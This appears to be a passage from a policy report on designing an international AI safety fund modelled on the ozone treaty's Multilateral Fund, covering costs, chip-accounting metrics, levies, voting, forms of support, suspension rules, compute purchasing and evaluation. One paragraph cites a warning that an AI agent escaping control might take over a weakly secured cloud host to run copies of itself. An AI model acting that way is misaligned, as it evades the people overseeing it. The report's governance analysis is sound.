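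A narrow obligation with a deadline, such as registering every large data centre within two years, is easy to check. The ozone treaty set deadlines of this kind. Registration alone, though, would prevent only some of the harm AI might do. A broad promise to govern AI responsibly would cover more, but it would allow the fund to pay for almost anything, as the Vienna fund for science and technology did. Governments could start with registration and accident reports and add duties as testing improves, much as the ozone treaty's members tightened their timetable.

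### Which costs would the fund cover?

The ozone treaty's rule of paying only incremental costs suits some parts of an AI agreement better than others.

| Cost | How to price it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Testing body | Salaries, computing time and access to models | Few people can do the work |
| Accident reporting | A small office and a shared database | Governments may report little in order to look safe |
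| Secure data centre | The extra cost over an ordinary one | Many countries have no data centre to secure |
| Forgone development | No reliable method | A government can exaggerate what it gave up |

Suppose a national testing body employs 25 people at $80,000 each and spends $1 million a year on computing. It would cost $3 million a year, so giving 60 countries one each would cost $180 million a year. Twelve regional bodies at $5 million a year each would cost $60 million, and could probably hire better people. Each country would still need an official or two to collect reports, like the small ozone offices that the Multilateral Fund pays for. But some governments may not want a neighbour's testers examining the systems their ministries use.

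For data centres, the fund could use the five levels of security defined by the research organisation RAND, which Belfield describes. A company at the third level can probably defend against criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but no AI company had reached that level when Belfield wrote. The fund could cover the cost of moving a data centre up a level. A university that only runs models anyone can download has much less to protect, so it may not need the money.

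The fund should probably not pay states for AI development they give up. China's CFC plants had production figures, so the Multilateral Fund could put a price on closing them, but a government that says it would have opened a frontier laboratory in 2029 has no comparable evidence. States with a serious programme could negotiate compensation separately, based on the chips and staff they had before the talks began.

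### What could replace a tonne of CFCs?

A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage wherever a factory makes it, so the Multilateral Fund could add up tonnes and compare projects by cost per tonne. AI risk has no such unit, because one model may be far more dangerous than a thousand others.

The usual substitute is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Governments like it because they can know it before training starts, whereas they often learn only afterwards what a model can do. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. But Gomes warns that someone can remove a model's safeguards with almost no compute. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which projects to inspect, but a poor measure of how much risk a fund has removed.

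A better measure for the fund might be the share of a country's advanced chips that inspectors can account for. Suppose sales records suggest that a country has 10,000 of these chips, and inspectors can find 8,500 of them in registered buildings, or 85%. If registration and inspection cost $1.7 million, that is $200 per chip found, and the fund could cap that figure, as the Multilateral Fund does for each industry. The fund should base its rewards on the share accounted for, because paying for every registered chip would encourage countries to import more.

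The total is the weak point, because sales records miss smuggled chips. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording each change of owner. Electricity use and satellite pictures could reveal some large hidden sites. None of these methods is as good as measuring CFC-11 in the air, which doesn't depend on anyone's records.

A country with 50 advanced chips needs other measures, such as the share of its high-risk public systems tested before use. Counting accident reports would be misleading, since they may rise only because the new office is working. Evaluators could instead send each office some realistic test reports and see how many it handles properly.

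### Who would pay?

A $3 billion fund lasting three years needs $1 billion a year. Under the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would owe about $220 million a year and China about $200 million. Assessment worked well for the Multilateral Fund, but China receives money from that fund as a developing country. It would be strange to treat one of the two leading AI powers that way, and China might like the standing that comes with being a donor. The US Congress is a harder problem because it may refuse to pay any fixed assessment. Voluntary pledges would be easier to agree on, but countries would be less likely to pay them.

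Governments could also put a levy on sales of advanced chips, which would be easier to collect than most levies because so few companies make them. If the world bought $500 billion worth of these chips a year, a levy of 0.2% would raise the whole $1 billion. But the countries where those companies are based would have to pass the levy into law, so this option would also need Congress's approval.

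Companies may offer computing time instead of money, and the fund then has to decide what it is worth. In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent Nvidia's H100 chip, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Computing time worth $100 million at the advertised price would have sold for about $78 million. The fund should value gifts at the prices customers pay.

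### Who would vote?

Developing countries are most likely to trust a fund that gives donors and recipients equal seats and requires a majority of each group to approve decisions. The United Nations proposed a looser arrangement for its AI fund, with a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including representatives of recipients. There would also be independent panels to assess proposals and an advisory group for smaller donors and civil society. That might work for ordinary grants, but in a safety bargain recipients are giving something up, so they have a stronger claim to a fixed share of the votes. Companies that sell to the fund could advise it but shouldn't vote.

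Velasco and colleagues propose that no donor to an AI fund should have more than 20% of the votes, and no vendor should supply more than 25% of the compute. They also propose that donors should pledge for three to five years at a time, and that the fund should keep a reserve that covers 12 months of planned spending.

Of the four figures, only the pledging cycle has much precedent. Gavi, the Global Fund, the Multilateral Fund and the Global Environment Facility all raise money on this cycle, although nobody has tested whether it works better than, say, a two-year one. Evidence supports the general idea behind the other three figures, but not the specific numbers.

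The United States put pressure on Gavi by withholding money, so the cap on votes would not have protected it. A cap on each donor's share of the money would do more, but the fund might have to turn some money away. With a 20% cap, if other donors gave $800 million, the fund could accept only $200 million from the largest donor.

COVAX's dependence on one Indian manufacturer is a good argument for spreading purchases among vendors. Limiting each cloud company to 25% of the fund's purchases is practical, since the fund would need only four of them. The same limit would be much harder to apply to chip designers, because most of those cloud companies rent out Nvidia's chips.

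In 2025 the Global Fund cut grants that were already under way, which shows why a reserve is useful. But a $3 billion fund that kept a year's spending in reserve could spend $750 million a year instead of $1 billion. Each of 60 states would get $12.5 million a year instead of $16.7 million. With a six-month reserve, each would get $14.3 million, and that reserve might be enough if donors had signed binding agreements.

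### Cash, credits, compute or hardware?

The form of payment affects how well the fund can enforce the agreement and how exposed the recipient is.

| Form | Can the fund suspend it? | How could a recipient misuse it? | Can the recipient resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Only the next instalment | Spend it on anything, including unregistered chips | No need to, since it is already money |
| Credits for AI services | Yes, within minutes | Ask for harmful help, which the company may detect | Fairly easily, by sharing accounts |
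| Remotely hosted compute | Yes, within minutes | Train or alter a model out of the host's sight | Yes, by subletting spare hours, though unusual use may give this away |
| Hardware | Hardly, unless the chips have remote locks | Almost anything, with nobody watching | Easily, and smugglers pay well |

Credits are the safest form of support for the donor, and they suit a ministry that wants a working medical assistant. Hosted compute suits researchers who want to adapt a model to their own language. The host can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is often enough to spot a large training run, but it may not know what the customer is training.

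The fund would also have to check the hosts. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tests cloud companies' reliability and security. It includes a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the smaller companies have "limited cybersecurity" and that an AI agent that escaped control might take one over to run more copies of itself. A safety fund that sent its customers to the cheapest host could make this problem worse.

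Cash is still the best way to pay testers and officials. The fund should release it in instalments after independent checks, as the Multilateral Fund does. Hardware makes most sense in small amounts, for places where internet connections are poor or records must stay in the country. The United Nations recommends a similar mix for the least prepared countries, with a little computing done locally and the rest in the cloud.

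Someone also has to bear the risk of changing prices. In the week to 28 November 2026, the rental price of Nvidia's H200 chip rose 14.7% while that of its newer B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents and the price of AI services also moved in opposite directions in 2026, according to Phillips' *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026). If the fund promises each country a number of dollars, the country bears this risk. If it promises chip-hours instead, the fund bears the risk and needs a bigger reserve. Letting countries switch between credits and compute once a year would help, since they could choose whichever had become cheaper.

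### Who checks, and who can cut a country off?

The fund should not do its own inspections. Its staff would want their projects to continue, and donors could press them to find fault with a country for unrelated reasons. Belfield's proposed agency, which could grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, could do the inspections instead. Inspectors wouldn't necessarily have to see what a data centre was computing. In one proposal that Belfield describes, they send a coded puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an unreported training run. If a separate panel then judged whether the country had broken the rules, no single body would collect the evidence, decide the case and control the money. This would take longer than letting the fund's board decide, but recipients would have more reason to trust the result.

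Before suspending a country, the panel could give it written reasons and 90 days to fix the problem. Payments would continue during an appeal. If the country lost the appeal, it would lose new compute and cash first, while services for hospitals and schools would run for another year so that it could find a replacement. In an emergency, such as good evidence of a dangerous training run, the host could stop that job at once, but would have to restore access after 14 days unless the panel agreed to the suspension. Every protection weakens the threat of suspension, so notice periods should be short for uses that can quickly do great harm and long for uses such as a clinic's chatbot.

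These rules don't help if the supplier's own government cuts the country off. In November 2026, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries while Washington tightened controls on Chinese access to chips, EconoTimes reported. A hospital in one of those countries could lose its servers because of something a Chinese company did. Hosted compute can be cut off in the same way. In a count that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had cloud data centres with AI chips, and 49 of the 101 cloud regions offering those chips were in the United States and China.

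The best protection is a promise in the agreement that exporting countries will license the fund's purchases in advance and withdraw a licence only for a breach the panel has confirmed. An exporting government could still break this promise, but it would then be breaking the safety agreement too. Spreading each country's services over two hosts under different governments would also help, as would keeping a smaller model on local machines as a backup.

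Dennis and colleagues suggest starting low-risk kinds of sharing, such as basic digital infrastructure, straight away. If donors funded these outside the safety agreement, a dispute over inspections would not threaten a village's internet connection. The agreement would offer fewer benefits, but withdrawing the remaining ones would be easier to justify.

### How to avoid being last in the queue

COVAX had too little money when other buyers were reserving vaccines, and a compute fund could easily have the same problem. In September 2026, Nanos and colleagues wrote that the supply of AI chips to rent had "gone to zero". By late November there was a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A fund could have signed good contracts in November, but only if it already had the cash and wasn't still waiting for its donors'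 legislatures to approve it.

Long contracts protect a buyer from shortages but can leave it overpaying if prices fall. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Anyone who had paid in advance for three years of that service would have wasted most of the money. The fund could reserve half of its compute for two or three years and buy the rest as needed.

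A fund could also use futures to protect itself against rising chip rental prices. The exchange operator CME planned to offer futures on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips (Dina, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, 2026). If regulators approve them, a fund could fix a price of $3 an hour today and receive $3 for every hour in its contract if the price rose to $6. That payment would cover the increase, but the fund would still need someone willing to rent it the chips. Futures pay out in money, so they would not help if an export ban applied or a host kept all its chips for a bigger customer.

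For that, the fund needs a legal claim on actual machines. Governments could require large cloud companies to offer it a small share of new capacity, perhaps 0.5%, at the market price. The companies would lose little money, but their other customers would have to wait slightly longer during a shortage.

### What $3 billion would buy

Suppose the fund spends $3 billion evenly over three years on 60 states and keeps no reserve. Each state gets about $16.7 million a year. At $2 an hour, running one chip continuously for a year (8,760 hours) costs $17,520, so each state could rent about 950 chips. But the $2 price is out of date, and at 28 November prices the same money would rent far fewer chips.

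| Chip | Price per hour | Chips each state could rent all year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, at the old price | $2.00 | 951 |
| H100 | $2.95 | 645 |
| H200 | $6.88 | 277 |
| B200 | $9.52 | 200 |

The newer chips are faster, so the smaller numbers exaggerate the difference. The rest of the example uses 645 H100s and assumes the price stays the same.

Such a cluster could handle about 11 million conversations a day with existing models, assuming each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second across many users and a conversation takes 5,000 tokens. That speed is plausible for a medium-sized model. Demand varies between day and night, so perhaps a quarter of the 11 million is realistic, which would still be enough for a busy national health service.

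The cluster could not compete at the frontier. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, the cluster would need about two and a half years to match the computation used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. It would take 12 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield says governments were starting to apply extra scrutiny in 2024.

But the same 645 chips would pass the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about six and a half weeks. If all 60 states pooled their chips, they could reach 10²⁶ in about 11 weeks. A safety fund could therefore pay for training runs that its agreement forbids, unless hosts limited job sizes and inspectors checked them.

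A sensible country would spend only part of the money on chips. With $5 million a year it could rent about 190, enough for roughly 800,000 conversations a day on the same assumptions. The other $11.7 million could pay for a safety office, a share of a regional testing body, internet connections for clinics, and people to record local languages and train staff. This is a substantial programme for a country of five million people, but in Nigeria, which has well over 200 million, the full $16.7 million is only about seven cents per person a year. Dividing the money equally among countries would therefore be hard to defend.

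### Planning the evaluation first

Most evaluations of earlier funds began after the money had been spent, so evaluators had to guess what would have happened without it. An AI fund could be evaluated better if it decided what to measure before paying anyone.

In the year before funding begins, the fund should record the starting position of every country that might join. Velasco and colleagues would have countries do this during the first 12 months of funding, but by then the money has begun to change things. The fund could survey clinics, schools and small firms about their use of AI, count registered chips, and record which safety laws and offices already exist. Independent surveyors should collect the figures, because governments paid by results have a reason to exaggerate, as Gavi discovered. The fund should keep a few measures the same throughout so that it can compare results with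 the starting position, and revise the rest as it learns, as Velasco and colleagues recommend.

The fund could then admit countries in stages. It probably couldn't prepare 60 national programmes at once, so it could draw lots among those that were ready and admit 20 a year. Countries still waiting would show roughly what happens without the fund. If the share of clinics using AI rose from 10% to 40% in the first 20 countries, and from 10% to 30% in the next 20 while they waited, the fund would appear to have added 10 percentage points.

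With so few countries, though, that could easily be luck. If countries typically differ from one another by about 20 points, the margin of error on the comparison is about 13 points either way. Good baseline data might reduce it to nine. Drawing lots among districts as well would be better, since 20 countries with ten districts each provide 200 places to compare. This works for clinics and schools but not for a national testing body, which serves the whole country.

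Governments will object to waiting for payment while they follow the rules. The fund could pay for every country's safety office from the start and stagger only the compute, credits and training. Evaluators would then learn less about whether the money improved compliance, but they could still get some evidence by comparing countries on either side of an income limit, as researchers did with Gavi.

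The United Nations wants its AI fund to publish an annual report on results, with independent evaluations as the work goes on, but to report spending only as a total. Reporting only the total would be a mistake, because nobody outside the fund could work out what a result cost in any one country. Setting aside 1% of the budget, or $30 million, would pay for surveys and for evaluators who answer to the agreement's members rather than the fund's managers.

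The fund's effect on whether states joined the agreement would be the hardest thing to measure, because nobody can randomly assign states to a treaty. Negotiators could at least record, with dates, what each government said it would accept before it learned how much money was on offer, and what it accepted afterwards. Governments would bluff, as India and China may have done over the ozone treaty, so the record should include evidence that is hard to fake, such as draft laws, budgets and orders for chips.
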